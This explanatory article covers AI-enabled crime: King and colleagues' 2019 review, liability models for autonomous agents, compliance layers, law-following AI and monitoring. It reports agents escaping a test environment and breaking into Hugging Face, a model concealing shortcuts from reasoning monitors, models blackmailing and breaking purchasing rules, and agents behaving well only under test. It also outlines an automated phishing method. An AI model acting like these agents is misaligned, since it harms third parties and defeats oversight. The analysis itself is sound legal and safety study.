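# Thomas C. King's proposed countermeasures and research agenda against AI-enabled crime

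## The 2019 paper, the four problems it found and the questions it left open

AI crime is a criminal act in which artificial intelligence (AI) plays an essential part, either as a person's tool or by acting on its own. Thomas C. King, Nikita Aggarwal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi named the subject and published its first systematic review in *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019). They reviewed the academic literature to find out which criminal threats from AI are both new and plausible, and what could be done about them. All four worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies digital technology and society. Aggarwal also belonged to the university's law faculty, and Taddeo and Floridi to the Alan Turing Institute in London.

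In 2018, King was a postdoctoral AI researcher in the Oxford Internet Institute's Digital Ethics Lab, according to the institute's *Dr. Thomas King wins the 2018 Simon Award* (2018). For his doctorate at Delft University of Technology, he developed software that detects when one set of legal rules violates another, which he described in *Governing Governance* (King, 2016). The software works from statements of the form "A counts as B in context C". For example, a government's vote for a rule change counts as enacting the change. From these statements, it derives what a lower-level law would require in a given situation and checks whether that outcome breaks a higher-level rule. King tried it by checking data retention regulations against the EU's Data Retention Directive and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. When the software found a conflict, it could also search for the smallest change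 to the rules that would remove the conflict.

### What counts as AI crime

King and colleagues included a threat in their review only if it met three criteria. It had to be plausible, meaning that it had already happened or was likely to happen with existing technology. AI had to be essential to it. It also had to be an offence in domestic law, which ruled out war crimes and other international crimes. They used English criminal law only because they needed a concrete legal system to work with.

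"Essential" is weaker than "necessary" here. King and colleagues illustrate this with a journey from Paris to Rome. A traveller could walk, so transport is not strictly necessary, but few people would make the trip without it. Likewise, an act is an AI crime if it probably would not have happened without the AI. The AI need not be sufficient for the crime, and the definition excludes AI that police use to investigate or prevent crime.

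King and his co-authors took their definition of AI from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth research project, which founded the field. Under that definition, a machine is intelligent if it behaves in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The definition concerns only behaviour, so they could discuss the actions of an AI agent (software or a robot that chooses what to do in pursuit of a goal) without supposing that it thinks or intends anything. This choice matters again when they discuss guilt.

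### How the authors searched, and when

In October 2017 King and colleagues searched Google Scholar, PhilPapers, Scopus, SSRN and Web of Science. A general search for AI and crime mostly turned up work on how police might use AI. They therefore took the areas of crime from Archbold, the standard manual for criminal law practitioners in England, and ran a separate search for each area.

Five areas of crime produced results: commerce and financial markets; drugs; offences against the person; sexual offences; and theft, fraud, forgery and personation. Nine produced nothing significant: money laundering, conspiracy, criminal damage, driving offences, weapons offences, crimes against the state, and offences against public order, public morals and the course of justice.

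Even where literature existed, there was little of it. The authors took the first 50 Google Scholar results for each of the five areas, but the other four databases returned only 40 results between them, and half of those were Scopus entries on drugs. Each of these searches also required the word "ethics", which probably excluded some technical papers on fraud or hacking. Finding no papers in a category is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot be used for that kind of crime, and the authors warn against drawing that conclusion from the gaps.

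They then went through the papers passage by passage, noting the area of crime, the threat and any proposed remedy, and searched by hand for further work that agreed or disagreed. Most of the countermeasures in the 2019 paper are therefore other people's ideas, including the four models of criminal liability, compliance layers (parts of an AI agent that block planned actions that would break the law) and watermarks (hidden signals that show where AI-generated content came from). King and colleagues collected and sorted these proposals and assessed their faults. They also contributed their own definition of AI crime and the research agenda.

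The literature search dates from October 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nothing in the review draws on today's kind of language model. When the authors call a threat plausible, they mean that it was plausible with the machines of 2017 and 2018. They doubted that a bot could manipulate one person over a long period, and expected that a criminal who wanted a sustained conversation would have a human take part.

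### The two founding experiments

King and colleagues rested the claim that AI crime is feasible on two pieces of research, neither of which involved an actual crime.

In 2016, Seymour and Tully's *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* presented a program that phishes individual Twitter users by sending them deceptive messages with malicious links. It first picks promising targets from their profiles, using signs such as job title and number of followers. It then reads a target's recent posts to find the person's most frequent topic and usual posting hour. A neural network writes a short tweet on that topic, and the program posts it in that hour with a shortened link, which hides the destination. Twitter suited the method because its users were accustomed to shortened links and broken English.

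The researchers tried the program on 90 users, and between 30% and 66% of them clicked. The range is wide because bots may have produced some of the clicks. Earlier work had found success rates of 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for large-scale manual spear phishing, in which people tailor each message. In the slides for their talk, Seymour and Tully also report a two-hour contest between the program and a person. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks, while the program reached 819 and got 275.

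A click alone is not a fraud, since the victim would still have had to type personal details into a form. The case also does not quite fit the paper's definition, because people were already writing tailored phishing messages by hand. AI was essential only to sending them so cheaply and in such numbers.

The second experiment concerned spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to execute them, to mislead other traders. A spoofer who wants to buy an asset might place a large order to sell it. Other traders take this as a sign of plentiful supply, and the price falls. The spoofer then cancels the order and buys at the lower price. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, asked when this would be a trader's best strategy.

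They modelled a trader who wants to build up holdings of two contracts in a rising market. Each state of the model is a particular mix of holdings, and one state is blocked because too few people are trading the contract in question. The trader can buy or sell either contract honestly, do any of these things by spoofing, or wait. A successful spoof moves the block out of the way. The researchers then calculated the value V of each state s with the standard equation

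V(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)],

where R is the reward or cost of taking action a, P is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ, set at 0.95, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The best action in any state is the one that yields the maximum.

When spoofing cost no more than honest trading, it was among the best actions in most states. From one starting point, a spoofer needed two steps to reach the target and an honest trader needed four. Raising the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, made honest trading the only optimal course. Making spoofs less reliable worked less well, because spoofing remained optimal in some states even when it had only a 10% chance of moving the block. In a separate simulation on past stock index prices, spoofing earned an average profit of 7.68%, compared with 6.85% for honest active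 trading and 5.83% for buying and holding.

King and colleagues describe this as manipulation that emerged while an agent explored its options and found that false orders were profitable. The 2015 version of the study does not support that description. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues included spoofing in the list of available actions and computed the best strategy from a complete description of the simulated market, with no trial and error by the agent. They found that spoofing is profitable when it is available and unpunished. The study does not show whether a trading agent would invent spoofing unprompted, which matters a good deal for criminal law.

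### Emergence, liability, monitoring and psychology

From the literature King and colleagues drew four general problems, which cut across the areas of crime.

Emergence is behaviour of one or more AI agents that their designers neither programmed nor expected. The paper shows how it could become criminal with an example of price fixing from the competition scholars Ezrachi and Stucke. Suppose two shops use pricing software, and each program detects the other's prices at once and matches any cut. A cut then wins no customers, so programs that learn from experience may both keep prices high, which has the same effect as a cartel even though nobody proposed one.

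The problem of liability arises because an AI agent can separate the two parts of most serious offences. These are the *actus reus*, which is the criminal act or omission, and the *mens rea*, which is the guilty state of mind the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Normally both belong to the same person. King and colleagues discuss an example from a 2017 article by McAllister in the *Minnesota Law Review*, in which an official deploys an AI agent to interrogate prisoners and the agent learns to use torture. If the official wanted this, the official had the guilty mind but the machine carried out the act. If the official neither wanted nor foresaw it, there may be no guilty mind, because the agent has no intentions. The *actus reus* is also in doubt, because the law requires a voluntary act and lawyers dispute whether a machine can perform one.

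The result may be a liability gap, in which an AI agent does what would be a crime but no person meets the conditions for guilt. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee, cited in the 2019 paper, Williams pointed to a perverse incentive for developers and users to avoid learning what their system is doing, since the less they know, the more easily they can deny liability. One possible solution is strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty state of mind, but Williams objected that criminal law's right to condemn people depends on that proof. Floridi (2019), in *Asking “Whodunnit?” in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that responsibility must in any case stay with the humans who design, develop and deploy the technology, but left open where it begins and ends.

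Monitoring is difficult for three reasons. It may be impossible to attribute an act to anyone, agents may act too fast or in too great numbers to be monitored, and a crime may cross from one system to another, as when a criminal copies someone's profile from one social network to a second that doesn't check the first. Drug smuggling illustrates the attribution problem. Between 2000 and 2016, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 cases against smugglers who used crewed submarines, with an average sentence of ten years. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to arrest, and without a record of who obtained it, investigators may never connect it to its owner.

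King and colleagues use "psychology" to mean AI's influence on a person's mental state, where that influence helps to cause a crime. People who trust a machine are easier to manipulate, and decades earlier the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had found users telling an early chatbot surprisingly personal things. Some writers also feared that humanlike machines, particularly sex robots, would make sexual violence seem normal. King and colleagues call this second worry speculation.

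King and colleagues mapped the problems onto the five areas of crime as follows.

| Area of crime | Threats in the literature | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and financial markets | Spoofing, price fixing, false promotion of shares | Emergence, liability, monitoring |
| Drugs | Smuggling by uncrewed vehicles, sale through bots | Monitoring, psychology |
| Offences against the person | Harassment by bots or faked videos, torture in interrogation | Emergence, liability |
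| Sexual offences | Machines that might encourage abuse | Psychology |
| Theft, fraud, forgery and personation | Phishing, cloned profiles, imitated voices | Monitoring |

The map is best read as a record of what scholars had discussed by then. For instance, it links theft and fraud only to monitoring, although the theft and fraud bots that the paper describes work by winning people's trust.

### The five directions for research

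The authors closed with what they called a tentative vision of five dimensions for future research.

King and his co-authors wanted more research on AI in interrogation, which only one paper had addressed, on theft and fraud in virtual worlds such as online games, and on emergent market manipulation, which researchers had studied only in simulations. They thought it plausible that AI would help criminals trick people into giving up information, but had found no real-world evidence of this. The literature did not cover homicide or terrorism, and they thought both were worth studying because of weaponised drones and self-driving vehicles.

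A tool built for lawful purposes can also serve criminal ones, a problem known as dual use. King and colleagues asked researchers to anticipate criminal uses beyond those already known and to find out whether restricting the release of AI technologies works. They noted that a malicious developer might rebuild whatever a responsible one had withheld or watermarked. But they feared that neglecting dual use would lead the public to reject AI and result in excessively strict regulation.

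King and colleagues began their discussion of security with a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which seven AI systems repaired their own weaknesses while attacking those of their rivals. A 2018 report on malicious AI had called AI one of the best hopes for defence against automated hacking. King and colleagues replied that relying on AI too heavily could backfire, and asked for research both on AI in cybersecurity and on alternatives that focus on people and social factors.

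The question about persons is who commits AI crime and why. King and his colleagues found little research on what might turn a programmer or user into an offender. They proposed long-term studies of victims, perpetrators and well-meaning developers from different educational, geographical and cultural backgrounds, to help predict how people come together to commit such crimes.

The last topic, organisation, concerns the groups behind the crimes, which could range from drug cartels to strangers who sell each other single services on the dark web. King and colleagues asked which forms of organisation go with which types of AI crime, and warned that AI may "deskill crime" and so open it to many more people. They searched three dark-web markets for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found nothing, but cautioned that sellers might offer such services under another name.

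## Who is liable when an AI agent carries out the crime

King and colleagues collected four models of criminal liability that might close the liability gap. Each model specifies who answers for the crime and what state of mind prosecutors must prove. They credit the models mainly to the criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy, but for one of them, command responsibility, they rely on McAllister's article about interrogation machines.

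A hypothetical case shows how the models differ. A firm connects an AI agent to a stock market and tells it to maximise profit, but nobody mentions spoofing. The agent discovers spoofing by trial and error, finds it profitable and keeps doing it. In the 2015 spoofing experiment, by contrast, the simulated trader had the option of spoofing from the start. The hypothetical case is difficult because intention is part of the offence. Cancelled orders alone do not prove spoofing, since traders lawfully cancel orders all the time.

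### Charging the AI agent

Under direct liability, the AI agent itself is liable for the crime, and the court attributes both the act and the guilty state of mind to it. Hallevy argued that AI systems analyse information in a way that parallels human understanding. King and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that, for practical purposes, we can treat any agent as if it had mental states.

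Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that some trading agents can form an intention in the technical sense that criminal law requires. Direct intent covers both a person's final aim and the steps they knowingly take towards it. An agent that spoofs to make a profit therefore intends the spoofing as a means.

But there is still nobody to convict, because an AI agent has no legal personality. Legislators could grant it legal personality, as they have to companies, to which courts can attribute the mental states of employees. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objected that an AI agent cannot take the stand to contest the charge, so punishing it would be mere discipline. Nerantzi and Sartor add that intention is not enough for guilt. Small children also act intentionally, but criminal law does not blame them, because they cannot yet respond to moral reasons.

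King and colleagues also worried that blaming the agent alone would let the engineers, users and companies behind it escape liability, so criminal law would deter them less. In the trading case, the firm would keep its profits if a court convicted only the program.

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), were more sympathetic to punishing AI but still rejected it. They thought one could make a coherent case for it by analogy with corporate crime and strict liability, and that convictions might deter developers and express society's condemnation. But punishing AI would require radical legal changes and might have significant drawbacks, so they preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, together with wider civil liability.

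### Charging the people behind it

Under perpetration by another, the agent is an instrument, and the real perpetrator is the programmer, manufacturer or user who intended the crime. The model works well if the firm wants its agent to spoof. Nerantzi and Sartor give the example of Navinder Sarao, a UK trader whose spoofing program helped set off a US stock market crash in 2010. Investigators traced the program back to Sarao, whose own intention supplied the *mens rea*. The model fails if the firm asked only for profit, because then no person intended the spoofing.

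The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a rule that would make intention easier to prove. Designers would have to build agents that refuse criminal orders by default, and only the deployer could explicitly override the refusal. Doing so would show that the deployer intended the harm. The rule would not help in the trading case, though, because "Maximise profit" is a lawful order. The agent would not refuse it, so the firm would have no refusal to override. For the rule to apply, the agent would have to detect that its own plan was spoofing, which is the function of a compliance layer.

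Command responsibility comes from military law. An officer is liable for crimes by subordinates if the officer knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. King and colleagues classify the required state of mind as knowledge, although "should have known" is closer to negligence. On the agent's first day of spoofing, the firm would probably escape liability. It could become liable once its staff see that the agent cancels nearly all its large orders and they leave it running anyway. The main obstacle is that the model is meant for organisations with a chain of command, such as armies and police forces, so legislators would have to extend it to trading firms. McAllister doubted that it would work even in those organisations as programs and their place in the hierarchy grew more complex.

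Under the natural-probable-consequence model, a developer or user can be liable even if nobody intended the crime or knew about it. The crime must have been a natural and probable result of their conduct, and they must have recklessly or negligently exposed others to the risk. King and colleagues suggest this model for market manipulation that emerges without human intent.

The question in the trading case is then whether a reasonable firm would have foreseen the spoofing. The firm can point out that nobody programmed the agent to spoof. A prosecutor can answer that spoofing is an old trick, that researchers showed in 2015 how profitable it is when nobody punishes it, and that the firm gave its agent a goal without limits. The court's answer will depend largely on how precisely it describes the harm, because a firm can foresee that a profit-seeking agent might break some rule much more easily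 than it can foresee exactly which orders the agent will place.

Some scholars therefore argue for "foreseeable unforeseeability", the idea that deploying an agent one knows to be unpredictable is itself the fault. Nerantzi and Sartor see two difficulties. Some abstract possibility of harm always exists, so if that is enough for guilt, the rule comes close to strict liability. Courts might instead treat a useful agent as an acceptable risk and acquit the deployer.

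King and colleagues don't address a further problem. As Nerantzi and Sartor note, the EU's directive on criminal sanctions for market abuse concerns intentional manipulation. Supervising an agent carelessly is not the same as intending to manipulate the market. So even if the spoofing was foreseeable, the firm may not be guilty of market manipulation unless legislators create an offence that covers negligence.

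| Model | State of mind required | Who answers | Result in the trading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct liability | Whatever the offence requires, attributed to the agent | The AI agent | Fails: the agent has no legal personality |
| Perpetration by another | Intention | Programmer, manufacturer or user | Fails: no person intended the spoofing |
| Command responsibility | Knowledge, or a failure to know what one should have known | Person in command | Could work once staff notice, if the law extended it to firms |
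| Natural and probable consequence | Recklessness or negligence | Developer or user | Works if spoofing was foreseeable and the offence covers carelessness |

### Many hands, and the option of a ban

Even when someone was careless, it may be hard to say who. Williams pointed out that it may be unclear which programmer was responsible for a line of code, or whether the system's behaviour came from its original code or from what it learned later. King and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and they list people who might be responsible, from those who commissioned and operated the agent to the lawmakers who allowed its use.

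Floridi had proposed getting around this problem by sharing responsibility among everyone who contributed to a bad outcome, even if each contribution looked harmless by itself. In the trading case, the firm, the software vendor and the engineers who set the agent's goal would all be responsible for the spoofing, and none of them could avoid responsibility by blaming the others.

Under Floridi's rule, people may be liable without being at fault, which raises Williams's objection to strict liability again. McAllister noted that merely lowering the required state of mind also causes problems, because the sentence for a serious offence may then be too light for the victim and too heavy for a defendant who did little wrong. Floridi's rule therefore seems better suited to compensation and fines than to prison.

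Others suggested banning AI agents wherever emergent crime is possible. A ban would make liability clear, because anyone who deployed such an agent would have broken it. But it would discourage people from designing agents that are safer than humans at the same task. King and colleagues concluded that lawmakers need a suitable definition of negligence, so that a total ban does not look like the only solution.

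### Deterring the machine instead

Nerantzi and Sartor would leave the liability gap open. They use the term "hard AI crime" for cases like the trading agent's, in which the agent intentionally commits a criminal act that no person intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Since nobody deserves blame in such a case, they don't think criminal law fails when it punishes nobody. But they think deterrence is missing, and they would provide it through a separate system of sanctions.

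Nerantzi and Sartor base the system on the economic theory of crime, which Gary Becker developed in the late 1960s. In this theory, offenders weigh the expected gain from a crime against the size of the punishment and the chance of getting caught. Critics object that people rarely reason like this, and that it is wrong to use people as mere instruments of deterrence. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to an AI agent that is built to maximise a numerical score, its utility, and has no moral rights.

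In their worked example, market manipulation brings a trading agent 10 units of utility if nobody detects it. If someone does, the agent keeps the 10 units but loses 2 in reputation, which leaves 8. Honest trading brings 2 units in either case. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected utility of manipulation is

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6,

so the agent manipulates the market. Now suppose that the law imposes a sanction of 100 units on detected manipulation. The expected utility becomes

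0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4,

and the agent trades honestly for its 2 units.

Nerantzi and Sartor want the sanction to exceed both the offender's gain and the victim's loss, because the aim is to stop manipulation altogether, whereas civil damages often just put a price on harm. They also want the sanction to have a limit, because authorities sometimes sanction the wrong party and an agent may have good reason to break a rule in a real emergency.

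With these numbers, any sanction above 38 would be enough. But the result is sensitive to the chance of detection. If the agent puts that chance at 5%, manipulation is worth 4.9 units even with the sanction of 100, so spoofing is worthwhile again. An agent that can learn to hide its spoofing can therefore respond to a heavy sanction either by stopping or by hiding the spoofing.

Under this system, people who were at fault would still be criminally liable. Users might have to pay the agent's sanctions even if they were not at fault, but paying would not give them a criminal conviction, so Williams's objection has less force here. Deployers would also have to make sure that their agents count expected sanctions as costs, or fit them with a compliance layer.

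Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that such agents were still rare and existed mostly in laboratories and universities. AI agents have since become common, but most of them run on language models, which fit the theory poorly. A language model has no list of utilities in which a programmer could enter a fine of 100. Developers can mention the fine in the model's instructions or penalise spoofing during training, but they cannot be sure the agent will weigh the fine as the formula requires.

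A training penalty also affects only detected behaviour. Google reported in October 2026 that after a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned fewer shortcuts but took more unmentioned ones. In the worked example, such a penalty could reduce the chance of detection and leave the offence as attractive as before. The fine would still influence the firm that pays it, and this seems the more promising route for language-model agents.

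### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. No person had directed them to. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

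Direct liability is even less practical here than in the trading case, since prosecutors would first have to decide which of the hundreds of agents to charge. Perpetration by another requires a person who intended the break-in, and there is no sign of one. King and colleagues used English law as their reference, and its basic hacking offence also requires intent. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person must intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised, so carelessness is not enough. The other two models depend on what OpenAI knew or should have known.

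Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, put that question before a civil court when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and misleading business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, return money that others lost because of them and pay $2,500 per violation. The court can order these remedies without finding anyone guilty of a crime.

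Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also accuses it of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests.

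OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents OpenAI knew about before July support the foreseeability argument. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before that attack are therefore better evidence, if the state can prove them.

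Bonta also says that OpenAI's models do not behave predictably. This is compatible with the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a company can expect some agents to escape without knowing where they will go. This is the "foreseeable unforeseeability" argument again, and it is easier to make in a civil case, where the state does not have to show that anyone deserves criminal punishment.

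The suit also bears on Williams's worry that developers benefit from not knowing what their systems are doing. Bonta treats OpenAI's late discovery of the attack as evidence of poor monitoring. If a court agrees, not knowing will no longer protect a company and will instead count against it.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, as The Straits Times reported in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but a problem that every lab has identified is difficult to present as unforeseeable.

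The competitors are also being sued. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in and then covers incidents at other organisations, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

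### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule, enacted by AB 316, is in California Civil Code section 1714.46.

The state's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, but it described Air Canada's attempt. In 2022, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about $812.

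The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even when that evidence was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted text explicitly allows such evidence. If other traders sued the firm in the spoofing case, the firm could not avoid liability by saying that the agent had acted alone. It could still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the spoofing, or that the software vendor was more to blame.

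It is less clear whether AB 316 applies to California's suit against OpenAI, since the rule concerns harm to the plaintiff and the state is suing largely over danger to the public. AB 316 also does not change criminal law. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, describes it as a rule for civil defendants. In a criminal trial for market manipulation, the firm could still argue that no human intended the spoofing, which would be a complete defence if the offence requires intention.

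## Constraining, monitoring and tracing AI agents

Liability rules take effect after an AI agent has caused harm. King and colleagues also collected proposals for preventing harm or noticing it early. One is to limit agents' autonomy by law. Germany, for instance, relaxed its rules for testing self-driving cars that stayed below a certain level of autonomy. Where the law permits more autonomy, developers would have to add technical safeguards, such as a compliance layer.

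### Compliance layers

To build a compliance layer, engineers write legal rules in a form that a machine can check. While the agent is running, the layer compares each of its plans with those rules and removes or changes the unlawful ones. The agent then chooses among the plans that remain. Some designs come with a mathematical proof that the agent will comply with the rules.

Suppose the trading agent from the previous section has a layer with the rule "never place an order that you plan to cancel". One of the agent's plans is to place a large sell order, wait for the price to fall, cancel the order and buy. The layer finds the planned cancellation and deletes the plan. A market regulator could not do this, because it sees the orders and cancellations but not the plan behind them.

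However, the rule is too broad because it would also block honest orders, such as one that a trader plans to cancel if bad news arrives. To allow such orders, the engineers would have to define exactly when a planned cancellation is deceptive, which is hard even for a court. The layer also works only if the agent's plan is available to check. The designs that King and colleagues reviewed suit agents that set out their plans as explicit steps, but a language model may act without writing down a plan, or do something other than what it wrote.

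If two shops' programs fix prices by each matching the other's, a layer that checks only one of them may find nothing unlawful. King and colleagues cite designs in which a layer oversees a whole group of agents and changes individual plans to prevent a collective wrong. To use such a design in a real market, competing firms would have to put their programs under the same layer.

King and colleagues distinguish regulation, which leaves it possible to break a rule (as a speeding fine does), from regimentation, which makes it impossible (as a car that cannot exceed the speed limit does). Compliance layers aim at regimentation, but even a mathematical proof guarantees compliance only as far as its assumptions hold in the real world.

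Regimentation also has a political drawback. Hildebrandt objected that computer code can govern behaviour much as law does, but that nobody can contest its application in court. King and colleagues thought that this objection applied fully to compliance layers. A trader accused of spoofing can argue before a judge that the orders were honest, and the judgment may clarify the law for others. If a compliance layer blocks an honest order, the trader faces no charge and so has no trial in which to make that argument. The objection matters most where the law is vague, as with spoofing. Lawmakers could partly address it by giving users a right to appeal against blocked plans.

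### Agents built to refuse illegal orders

Compliance layers require someone to translate the law into code. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is no longer necessary, because leading AI systems can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. They propose that developers design agents to obey the law in general and to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve.

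They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that seems worth the risk. By this definition, an agent under Nerantzi and Sartor's system of sanctions that avoids spoofing only because of the fine is still a henchman.

O'Keefe and his co-authors give priority to core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that may be illegal. They would place legal duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons.

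O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that liability after the fact is enough where the stakes are high. Lawbreaking by agents may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, companies may be unable to pay, and legal immunities often protect governments. They therefore want agents that do government work to reach a minimum score on a test before they can be deployed. They are less sure about requiring this of private companies, and also consider a lighter duty to disclose which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it follows them.

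*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) reports an experiment on how well instructions alone constrain AI agents. Twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. Their instructions included an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked the environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200.

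When the regulation clearly required a certified supplier and there was no competing pressure, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models, in one case from 100% to 34%, and stayed at 100% in the other five. Across varied wordings and fines, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Pressure from managers and employees also caused many violations.

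The fine equalled the saving from breaking the rule, but audits were unlikely, so the expected fine was much smaller than the saving. This result supports Nerantzi and Sartor's view that sanctions should exceed the offender's gain. It also shows that announcing a weak sanction can be worse than announcing none, because some models then treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

Okamoto and colleagues tested mostly open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A rule in a prompt is also much weaker than training an agent to follow the law, so their results count against relying on instructions rather than against O'Keefe's proposal as a whole. In this case, ordinary purchasing software could have prevented every violation by rejecting uncertified suppliers. Regimentation works well when a rule depends on a fact a computer can look up, and badly when it depends on intention.

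In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) criticises the technical part of the proposal. An agent may learn to look law-abiding in tests and behave differently once oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The legal part seems workable to Hernandez Delgado, since Spain already lets courts and regulators fine investment funds that are not legal persons.

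Hernandez Delgado cites Anthropic's tests of 16 models in simulated companies, in which every major model committed a harmful act, such as blackmail, in at least some runs. Explicit prohibitions reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. In a more encouraging study, eight models received 322 requests for help with violating the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. But those requests were blatant, and AI agents used in business will usually face subtler ones.

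Another objection is that an agent following only the wording of a law may find a technically lawful way to cause the harm the law was meant to prevent. To follow the law's purpose, the agent needs moral and social judgement, which brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and his colleagues hoped to avoid.

These criticisms count more against the pre-deployment test than against the aim of building law-abiding agents. O'Keefe and his co-authors themselves say that agents will not follow the law by default and may deceive people. If a good score is weak evidence of later behaviour, a single test cannot justify leaving an agent unsupervised. Hernandez Delgado recommends repeated tests in varied settings, monitoring after release and the power to restrict an agent's capabilities.

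Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list choices that anyone designing such a scheme must make, including whether to require formal guarantees or accept probable compliance. The older compliance layers offer guarantees for a few precise rules, while law-following language models offer probable compliance with many vague ones. With either approach, someone has to decide which country's law applies when the developer, server, user and victim are in different places.

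### Testing in simulated markets

Both approaches depend on developers to build lawful agents. Dave Cliff and Linda Northrop proposed that regulators instead test each new trading algorithm in a simulated market and decide, from its effect on the whole system, whether its owner may use it in the real one. King and colleagues saw this as a way to deal with owners who ignore the law and leave out the compliance layer. The test would work only if exchanges refused uncertified algorithms, because these owners might otherwise skip it.

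Suppose a regulator runs a simulation 1,000 times, with slightly different starting conditions each time, and the price of a share collapses in 20 runs. The regulator can then study those 20 runs to see what caused the collapses. The method is well suited to emergence because it is useful even if nobody programmed the algorithm to cause a collapse.

The regulator still doesn't know when a collapse will happen. Markets are chaotic, so tiny differences in starting conditions can lead to very different outcomes, and no simulation can include every trader's orders and reactions. Before the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010, a good model might have shown that one very large sale could set off a chain reaction, but it could not have predicted the date. If 20 of 1,000 runs end in collapse, the real risk is not necessarily 2%, because that figure depends on how closely the simulated traders resemble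 real ones. For the same reason, a simulation with no collapses does not prove that an algorithm is safe.

Language-model agents may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which is why Okamoto and colleagues set their test in an ordinary workplace chat. The agents may also leave the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in, so regulators would need secure facilities as well as realistic models.

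### Predictors and simulated crime patterns

King and colleagues found four proposals for monitoring AI agents already in use. The first is to build predictors from knowledge of a specific kind of crime. General machine-learning detectors look for statistical signs that offenders can also learn about. A predictor for company fraud can use facts about the company, such as whether it has an audit committee or whether fraud would be profitable. To catch cloned profiles, a social network can ask users whether a "friend" who writes to them is messaging from where they would expect.

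These predictors were meant for human offenders, and a missing audit committee is a poor predictor of what a company's AI agent will do. But the same approach can work for agents if the monitor knows the rules of the task. In the purchasing experiment, a monitor could compare every order with the list of certified suppliers. It could also read the agents' reasoning, since the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, but it should still check the orders to catch the other 4%.

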